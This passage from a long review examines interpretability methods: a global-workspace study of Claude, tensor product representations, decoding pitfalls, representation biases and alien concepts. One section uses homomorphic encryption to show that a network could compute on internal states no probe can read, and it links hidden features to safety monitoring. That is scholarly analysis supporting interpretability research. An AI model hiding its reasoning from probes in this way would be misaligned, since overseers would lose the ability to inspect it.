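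The evidence for flexible generalisation is more mixed. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so several operations use the same representation. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps gave the predicted answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them along directions that the lens does not detect.

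### Swapping Spanish for French

Global workspace theory predicts that well-practised skills can run without the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in an easily recognised language that the text never named, and set tasks that all depended on knowing the language. These are the results of swapping "Spanish" for "French" with one passage:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
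| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers to the first four kinds of question changed almost every time, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all six. So the name can be present in the J-space even when the model doesn't need it, and reading the lens alone would not show whether the model needs it.

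The researchers edited only the tokens of the question, so the model could still use unaltered activations from the Spanish passage. This was true for every task, but it may have helped more with continuing the passage, since the model could imitate the Spanish words.

An experiment on line lengths is less open to this objection. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with regular line breaks, it has to track the number of characters in a line. The lens showed no numbers during this task. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every token changed the answer to "65". When the model had to give only the first letter of the count, the same swap changed it from F to S. The swap did not move the line breaks, but with no numbers in the lens, there was little to swap. The experiment does show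 that the model can use a count without putting it in the J-space, and can put it there when a question requires it.

### Removing the workspace

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except any for words that the model was most likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

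In tests on fourteen tasks, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, simple ciphers and sonnets, where it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

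Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. But most of the tasks the model could still do have their answers in the prompt or on a short list, while most of the tasks it did worse on require it to produce new words. Removing directions that promote words might harm performance on the second group even if those tasks needed no deliberate reasoning. The model also did worse on trivia questions, which fits this explanation well because recalling a fact is usually considered automatic.

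The researchers also suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" for a language model. This would make the prediction impossible to refute, since any task the model could still do after the removal would count as automatic. To test the theory, someone would need to classify the tasks as automatic or not before removing anything.

### What two workspace theorists accept

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, in which neurons with long-range connections, concentrated in the prefrontal cortex and other associative areas, amplify a selected piece of information and share it across the cortex. Dehaene and Naccache call the Anthropic findings "a landmark in consciousness research" in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged drafts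 with the Anthropic team while writing it, and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft, so it isn't a fully independent review.

They hold that a conscious machine must make information globally available for flexible use and must monitor itself. They accept that the J-space meets the first requirement, and they are impressed that it emerged from training without anyone designing it. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

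One such sign came from telling the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The word "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model was trained to be an assistant. It never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model might be registering its failure to suppress the concept. However, the concept entered the J-space in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes for comparison, and "damn" could be a reaction to the instruction itself.

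### All-or-none entry and limited capacity

In people, entry into the workspace is abrupt. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, activity suddenly grows and spreads through the cortex, a process called ignition. A stimulus exactly at the threshold sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't, and intermediate responses are rare. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the first draft of the Anthropic paper had not shown anything similar.

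In reply, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous words. They replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They then measured where each layer's activation was on the line between its values for pure B (0) and pure A (1). If a layer simply passed on the mixture, α = 0.6 would give about 0.6, and the early layers behaved roughly like this. From about layer 38 of 100, activations stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle layers usually settled on one country or the other.

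This looks like ignition, but activations outside the J-space also became all-or-none, only slightly later, so the abrupt choice may be a general feature of the model's middle layers rather than a rule for entering a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues responded by having the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were in the J-space at any time across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two were in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared in the J-space after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. A new category displaced the old one within a few words. The 25 directions therefore often describe one topic rather than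 25 separate ideas.

People also find it hard to do two demanding things at once. The model could hold two concepts at once with almost no interference. But when it had to hold a concept and do a calculation while copying a sentence, the two rarely appeared at the same token, and the answer reached the lens's top five in 72% of trials, down from 95%. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the system has limited capacity but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

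### Recurrence, a body and lasting memory

Other differences come from how the systems are built. Loops between brain areas keep a thought active, and the brain stays active even without input. A transformer passes information through its layers once per token and does nothing between prompts. Dehaene and Naccache see two partial substitutes for these loops: successive layers can carry out successive steps, and each token the model writes becomes part of its next input.

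They also doubt that Claude's sense of self is anything like a person's. Claude has no body that occupies a place in the world and signals pleasure or pain. It also has no lasting memory of events, since a conversation leaves its weights unchanged, so they think it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time. They are less concerned that the J-space is spread over ordinary units instead of having its own neurons, which they regard as an implementation detail.

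They proposed several tests from human research, and Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of one. In people, avoiding a word that something has just brought to mind seems to require awareness, while saying it does not. The model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country described. But when the model had to name a different one, removing the direction made it roughly five times as likely to give the forbidden answer, measured over 63 such items. Removing the direction for another member of the same category had a much smaller effect. This is stronger evidence than a general loss of ability would be, because the theory predicted which of two closely matched tasks would suffer.

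### Access and experience

None of these experiments measures whether a language model feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question, and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says the results do not answer it.

When researchers removed J-space directions while Claude described its stream of consciousness, its writing stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described someone else opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space therefore supports writing about experience in general, not just Claude's descriptions of itself. A novelist's skill would also require this ability, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences of its own.

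On Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of something simply means that it has entered the workspace. They expect the supposedly separate problem of subjective experience to disappear once the functions are understood. They acknowledge that a critic could argue that if Claude has a workspace but obviously feels nothing, the theory is wrong. The two sides could agree on every measurement in the paper and still disagree about experience.

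### Symbols inside vectors

Cognitive scientists have long modelled language and logic with symbols arranged in structures, which seem very unlike vectors. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks represent such structures implicitly. Their starting point is a proposal from 1990 called the tensor product representation. It gives each item (a "filler") a vector f and each position (a "role") a vector r, multiplies every number in f by every number in r, and adds up the results:

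h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W and b reshape the sum to fit the network's activations. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). Adding only the word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's vectors, and checked whether the network still gave the right output. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the output was almost always right when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. The method failed when every letter had the same role.

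They then applied it to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical transformation. They replaced the activations in every layer for the whole input, except for text that never varied. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

The formula also allows precise edits. To move "polite" from the object of a sentence to the subject, the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" as object and added the vector for "polite" as subject. GPT-OSS then transformed "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit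 was 90%.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the formula just stored a separate vector for each combination, such as "cats as subject", by leaving some combinations out when fitting it. In nearly all the small networks, the formula still predicted the missing combinations much better than chance, which it could do only if the networks combined items and positions systematically.

The researchers supplied the roles. For GPT-OSS, a program written for each task labelled each word's role, such as an adjective describing the object, and passed the label to the formula. The result shows that the model's later processing can use vectors organised in this way, but not how the model assigns roles. McCoy and colleagues also point out that a formula with detailed roles can fit a network that uses simpler ones.

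### The ingredients of jealousy

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) applied a similar strategy to jealousy of other people's success. Psychologists who study this emotion say it depends on whether the other person has done better and whether the success is in an area that matters to one's identity, so a pianist might envy a better pianist but not a better swimmer.

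Shou and Guan used Google's Gemini to generate 200 pairs of short scenarios for each factor and for jealousy itself. The two scenarios in a pair differed only in the factor under study. The researchers averaged the differences between the model's activations for the two scenarios to get a direction for that factor. After removing the overlap between the directions, they used regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the model's representation of jealousy. As a control, they did the same for whether the events took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should not affect jealousy.

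In eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the representation of jealousy was roughly a weighted sum of the two factors. Adding or subtracting the factors' directions raised or lowered the models' judgements of jealousy, so the models use these directions to make those judgements.

Shou and Guan conclude that the models treat the other person's superiority as the trigger and personal relevance as a multiplier, as people do. A weighted sum does not quite fit that description. If nobody has done better, a multiplier should produce no jealousy, but in a sum, relevance would still add some. The weekday control is also easy to pass. In the scenarios with a superior rival, the main character does badly, so the direction might partly represent failure or disappointment. A control scenario in which the character fails and no one else succeeds would test this.

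The models were also judging scenarios, and their training text contains a great deal about who envies whom and why. A model could learn the psychological theory of jealousy from that text without having any process that works like jealousy.

### The same answer by a different procedure

All three projects face the difficulty, captured in Marr's levels, that two systems can solve the same problem with different procedures. Suppose one system adds 36 and 59 column by column, and another combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Both answer 95, but their mistakes would differ. The first would answer 85 if it failed to carry, while the second might answer 105 if its estimate was too high.

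Language models do not reliably explain how they reach their answers. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from Anthropic in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. They compare this to people, who also often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

Decoding can sometimes show that the procedures differ even when the behaviour matches. Linguists usually describe a sentence as a tree, in which an adjective belongs to a noun and the noun to a larger phrase. McCoy and colleagues examined what seven language models store at the full stop after a sentence. Describing each word by its place in the sequence fitted these activations much better than describing it by its place in the tree. In GPT-OSS's grammatical tasks, by contrast, edits worked when they respected sentence structure but mostly failed when they respected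 only word order. Whether a language model matches the linguists' account therefore depends on which activations researchers examine and what the model is doing.

Similar results in people and language models can also have different causes. If a tone comes a second or two before a puff of air, people learn the connection only if they are aware of it, apparently because they have to keep the tone in mind during the gap. If the tone and the puff overlap, people can learn the connection without being aware of it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried an equivalent for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space did more harm when there were more words between the two, and no harm when there were none.

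That is the human pattern, but Claude doesn't have to keep "violin" in mind, because its attention modules can retrieve the word directly no matter how many words follow it. Removing the J-space might instead make it harder to pick out the right word from a longer list. One way to help separate the two explanations would be to add irrelevant words before "violin", which would lengthen the list without lengthening the gap.

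## What activations alone cannot show

Many of the problems described so far came from missing controls or badly fitted decoders, which better experiments could fix. Other limits would remain even if researchers recorded every unit perfectly and trained the best possible probe.

### From decoding to representing

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, attack an inference they call the "decoder's dictum": if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as four premises:

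1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about the difference.
2. If a pattern of activity represents something, there must be a way to decode it, because the brain has to read its own signals.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier is a fair stand-in for the brain's own decoding, because neurons can also compute weighted sums.

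Together, these premises seem to imply that the brain can use whatever a linear classifier can decode. Ritchie and colleagues object to the premise about linear classifiers. A neuron may well compute a weighted sum, but not necessarily the one the classifier found. The classifier will use any difference between the conditions, including ones the brain ignores.

A classifier can easily decode the orientation of a striped pattern from scans of V1. This area does represent orientation, but a typical voxel is too coarse to separate the columns of neurons that respond to different orientations. The classifier may be using an uneven sampling of those columns, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even when researchers correctly conclude from decoding that an area represents a feature, the classifier may have used something other than the brain's own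 code for that feature.

Comparing decoding accuracy across brain areas does not show which area specialises in a feature. In one study, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ specialises in motion. Poor decoding also does not mean that an area lacks the information. In part of the macaque face system, researchers could not decode whose face the animal saw from scans, although they found strong evidence of that information in recordings from single neurons there.

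Decoding can also succeed when the two codes differ. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. The systematic mapping between the two forms was enough for the decoding to succeed.

These objections apply less strongly to artificial networks, because researchers know which weighted sums the next layer computes. Interventions weaken the objections further. Poldrack argues that brains contain real representations, partly on the grounds that a pattern of activity can have its usual effect without its usual cause. When researchers used light to activate chosen neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that was not there. The equivalent for a network is steering, which changes its activations directly, although such interventions can produce false positives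 by activating pathways the network does not normally use.

Ritchie and colleagues instead suggest using a psychological model to predict behaviour from activity patterns. In one such model, people decide faster when the evidence is far from the boundary between two categories. In two studies, people did respond faster when their brain activity was farther from a classifier's boundary. A correlation with behaviour would not be enough without such a model, because activity in an early area can predict a choice that depends on later processing.

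Both remedies test a candidate that somebody has already found. Neither shows whether there are others.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on tasks for which they knew every relevant feature in advance. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. One had to copy a single input, A. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

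easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The other 27 inputs were noise. The second feature is hard because changing any one of its four inputs reverses the answer, so no single input is informative. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one more slowly, but it eventually got both right on every new example. Each output was a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the two features had the same role from that point on.

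The researchers measured how much of that layer's variance each feature explained. This is the R² for predicting the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 3 when the easy feature is present and −3 when it is absent, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the easy feature explains 90% of it and the hard one 10%, even though a linear probe can decode both perfectly.

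Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often plot a layer's activations along the top two. In the real network, this plot showed one cluster for each value of the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone with only the plot might conclude that the network only copies an input.

Regression has the same weakness when its score is the share of variance explained. A model of the two-unit layer that contained only the easy feature would score 0.9. This weakness may also help explain why Jin and colleagues' SAE reconstructions stopped a robot despite their high score.

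To see the effect on RSA, compare the two-unit layer with networks that compute only one feature. With one stimulus for each combination of the features, there are six pairs, two for each row of this table:

| How the two stimuli differ | Distance, both tasks | Distance, easy task only | Distance, hard task only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
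| Both features | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

The network that does both tasks has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the easy-task network and zero with the hard-task network, although it does the hard task perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues' *Representation biases* discusses similar results from trained networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks even looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like each other.

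If brains have similar biases, the near-ties among 224 networks in predicting visual cortex might reflect simple features that nearly any training produces. Such biases could also make noise ceilings misleading. Two people might encode a complex feature in incompatible ways, and researchers who based the ceiling on their agreement would count the difference as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without containing that feature. Nobody has shown that brains have these biases, but researchers who compare brains with networks usually assume that brains lack them.

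The hard feature mattered no less than the other, even though it accounted for a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues steered the network along each feature's direction and could reverse its answer about that feature. Only extremely large pushes also affected its answer about the other feature. Reversing the answer took a smaller push for the hard feature.

### Why the easy feature takes up more room

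Easy features explain more of the variance in activations partly because networks usually learn them first. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

The number of ways to compute each feature also matters. There is essentially one way to copy an input, apart from rescaling or mixing units. But two hidden units can determine whether inputs X and Y differ in at least two ways:

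| X and Y | Units for "X or Y" and "X and Y" | Units for "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The "or/and" network subtracts its second unit from its first. The "but not" network, which is the light-sensor network with readings limited to 0 and 1, adds its units. The "or/and" network has the same activations for 0 and 1 as for 1 and 0, so nobody can tell from them which input was on. The "but not" network's activations distinguish those two cases but are the same for two zeros as for two ones. No decoder can therefore fully translate either network's activations into the other's, even though the two networks always give the same answer.

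A real network can mix several such designs, spreading the hard feature over patterns that a single yes-or-no label does not capture. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by giving a separate label to every combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard one first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. The two causes together therefore explain most of the bias.

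Other details of training had similar effects. Features present in only 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones usually explained more variance. But the bias did not always favour simple features, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that such features always look too important. In one experiment with images, residual networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

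One could argue that there is no bias, because the features require different computations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, but they are concerned about inferring importance from variance. Weighting every direction equally would not solve the problem. The two outputs of their small network depend on only two directions in the last hidden layer, so equal weighting would give far too much weight to the other directions, which do not affect behaviour.

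A probe with the right labels would have found the hard feature immediately, so the danger is greatest for methods that search for the most prominent features. Interventions do not remove this danger, because researchers often use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to change. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm others that normally contribute, making that feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then looking for what drives each part of it. This is feasible for a network with two outputs, but much harder for a language model or a brain.

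### Computing with encrypted numbers

In principle, a system could use features that no ordinary probe would find. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A tiny version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a secret odd number p and random whole numbers q and r, and calculate:

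c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, divide it by p and keep the remainder. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. If p is 101, one encryption of the bit 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 404 = 409.

| Operation on the encrypted numbers | Result | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 714 + 409 | 1,123 | 12 | 0, which is (1 + 1) mod 2 |
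| 714 × 409 | 292,026 | 35 | 1, which is 1 × 1 |

These two operations are enough for any logical calculation, although the random part grows at each step, so a full scheme has to limit it. Adding four encrypted bits would compute Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature. But 714 and 409 have nothing obvious in common, and one is even while the other is odd. Real schemes use far larger numbers so nobody can find the key by trial and error.

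This proves that a system can compute correctly and systematically even if someone without the key can learn nothing useful from its internal patterns. A failed probe therefore cannot show that information is absent. How much information seems available depends on the decoding method, as *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* points out about brain scans.

It does not show that trained networks do anything similar, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Ordinary training does not reward a network for hiding its intermediate results, and encrypted computation is too slow for many practical uses. A network with readable outputs would also have to decrypt its results, so its weights would have to contain the key, and researchers can inspect the weights. It is more plausible that a network would store information in a format that is hard to decode with a linear probe.

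### A chip whose workings were known

Standard methods can fail even on a system that wasn't designed to hide how it works, such as a microprocessor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience analyses to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple and Atari computers, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor and check their conclusions, because engineers already knew how the chip worked.

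Disabling transistors one at a time showed that some were necessary for only one of the games. These transistors carry out elementary operations that have no special connection to any game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed, but this revealed little about their function. The analyses found real patterns in the data, but the patterns did not explain how the chip processes information.

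A chip is not much like a brain or a trained network. It runs every program on the same circuits, and two games differ mostly in the instructions in memory. Three games are a small sample of what the chip can do, and "the game stops" is a much cruder result than the particular set of legal moves that researchers predicted in Othello. The study therefore makes a good case for trying a method on a system with known workings before trusting it on an unknown one, but it does not show that current methods fail on neural networks.

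### What the weights add to the activations

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, argues that hidden activations do not fully describe what a network computes, even locally. The argument concerns feedforward networks whose units, like L and R in the light-sensor network, replace negative sums with zero. For almost every input, such a network behaves like a simple linear formula as long as the input changes only slightly. The "knowledge matrix" records that formula:

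M(x) = [J(x) diag(x) | c(x)]

J(x) holds the slope of each output with respect to each input, diag(x) multiplies each slope by the input's value, and c(x) is the part that comes from constants. Each row of the matrix adds up to one output. The light-sensor network has one output, so its matrix has one row. The table compares this network with two altered versions, all with readings of 5 and 2.

| Network | Hidden activations | Knowledge matrix | Output |
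| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (3, 0) | [5, −2, 0] | 3 |
| L's input weights doubled and its output weight halved | (6, 0) | [5, −2, 0] | 3 |
| L's weight for the left reading doubled, and a constant of −5 added to L | (3, 0) | [10, −2, −5] | 3 |

Doubling and halving L's weights changes the activations but not what the network computes. Adding the constant leaves the activations for this input the same but changes the output for other inputs. If the left reading rises to 6, for example, the original network outputs 4 and the altered one outputs 5. Armenta proves that both kinds of change are possible in general, under mild conditions.

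The rescaling result is a serious concern when comparing networks by the distances between their activations. According to Armenta, none of the eight standard similarity measures that returned a value was fully invariant to such rescaling. The result matters much less for a probe or a steering experiment on one frozen network, because the weights are not rescaled during the experiment.

Researchers could detect the added constant by recording more inputs, but this would not reveal every change. If the output unit subtracted R instead of adding it, every hidden activation would stay the same for every input, yet readings of 2 and 5 would give −3 instead of 3. To find such a change, researchers have to examine the later weights or run the later layers, as intervention experiments do.

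The knowledge matrix describes the function a network computes but leaves out most of Marr's middle level, which is how the network computes it. Two networks that compute the same function near an input generally have the same matrix there, even if their internal steps differ. For example, a network that subtracted the smaller reading from the larger would have the same matrix as the light-sensor network. The matrix is useful for checking whether two networks do the same thing locally, but it can't replace hidden activations in an explanation of how they do it.

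Armenta also acknowledges that existing methods based on slopes capture the same information if they account for the constants. In a test of detecting images altered to fool a classifier, activations from the last hidden layer worked better than the matrix with five of six detectors and against all 16 kinds of attack.

### Concepts without human names

Even a complete record of activations and weights might contain distinctions that people have no concept for. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call these "xeno-representations". If M is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, and H is the part that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are whatever remains:

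X = M \ H

Their formal argument begins with counting. Each property of a network's internal state corresponds to the set of possible states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are more such sets than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

This counting argument has very little bearing on trained networks. Real networks have a finite number of states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, so one could in principle describe any property by listing its states, though the list may be too long to be practical. Even three on-off units have 8 possible states and therefore 2⁸ = 256 properties. But nearly all properties counted this way are arbitrary collections of states that the network never uses. The same count would apply to a pocket calculator, so it is not evidence that a network has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept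 that whether X contains anything is a question for experiments.

Their argument about search methods is stronger. Probes and Network Dissection can find only concepts that researchers have listed in advance. Even methods that start without labels are often considered successful when people can name what they find. Studies that use these methods would therefore report mostly familiar concepts, regardless of what the networks contained.

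Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose to separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers would look for a structure that recurs across contexts and has specific, repeatable effects when they change it, even though every proposed description of it is weak or unstable. This is a sensible way to search, and it could be useful for safety monitoring even if researchers later found an ordinary name for every candidate. The examples so far are hypothetical, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule.

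The best reply is that people can invent new concepts when they need them. There was no word for a grid cell before researchers found one, and the code for the Othello board looked nonlinear until someone thought to label the pieces "mine" and "yours". A feature can also seem nameless because the method that found it mixed several unrelated things, or because nobody has looked hard enough. In the dispute over superposition, for instance, Cammarata now describes the supposed cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes.

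Whether X is empty depends on what counts as an "adequate" concept. If any description can be dismissed as inadequate, no discovery could show that X is empty. A clearer test would be to give people as many examples as they want and ask them to predict when the feature will be active on new inputs. If they could learn to do this, it would matter little that they had no existing word for the feature. If they kept failing while the feature's effects stayed stable and specific, the feature would be a serious candidate for a xeno-representation.
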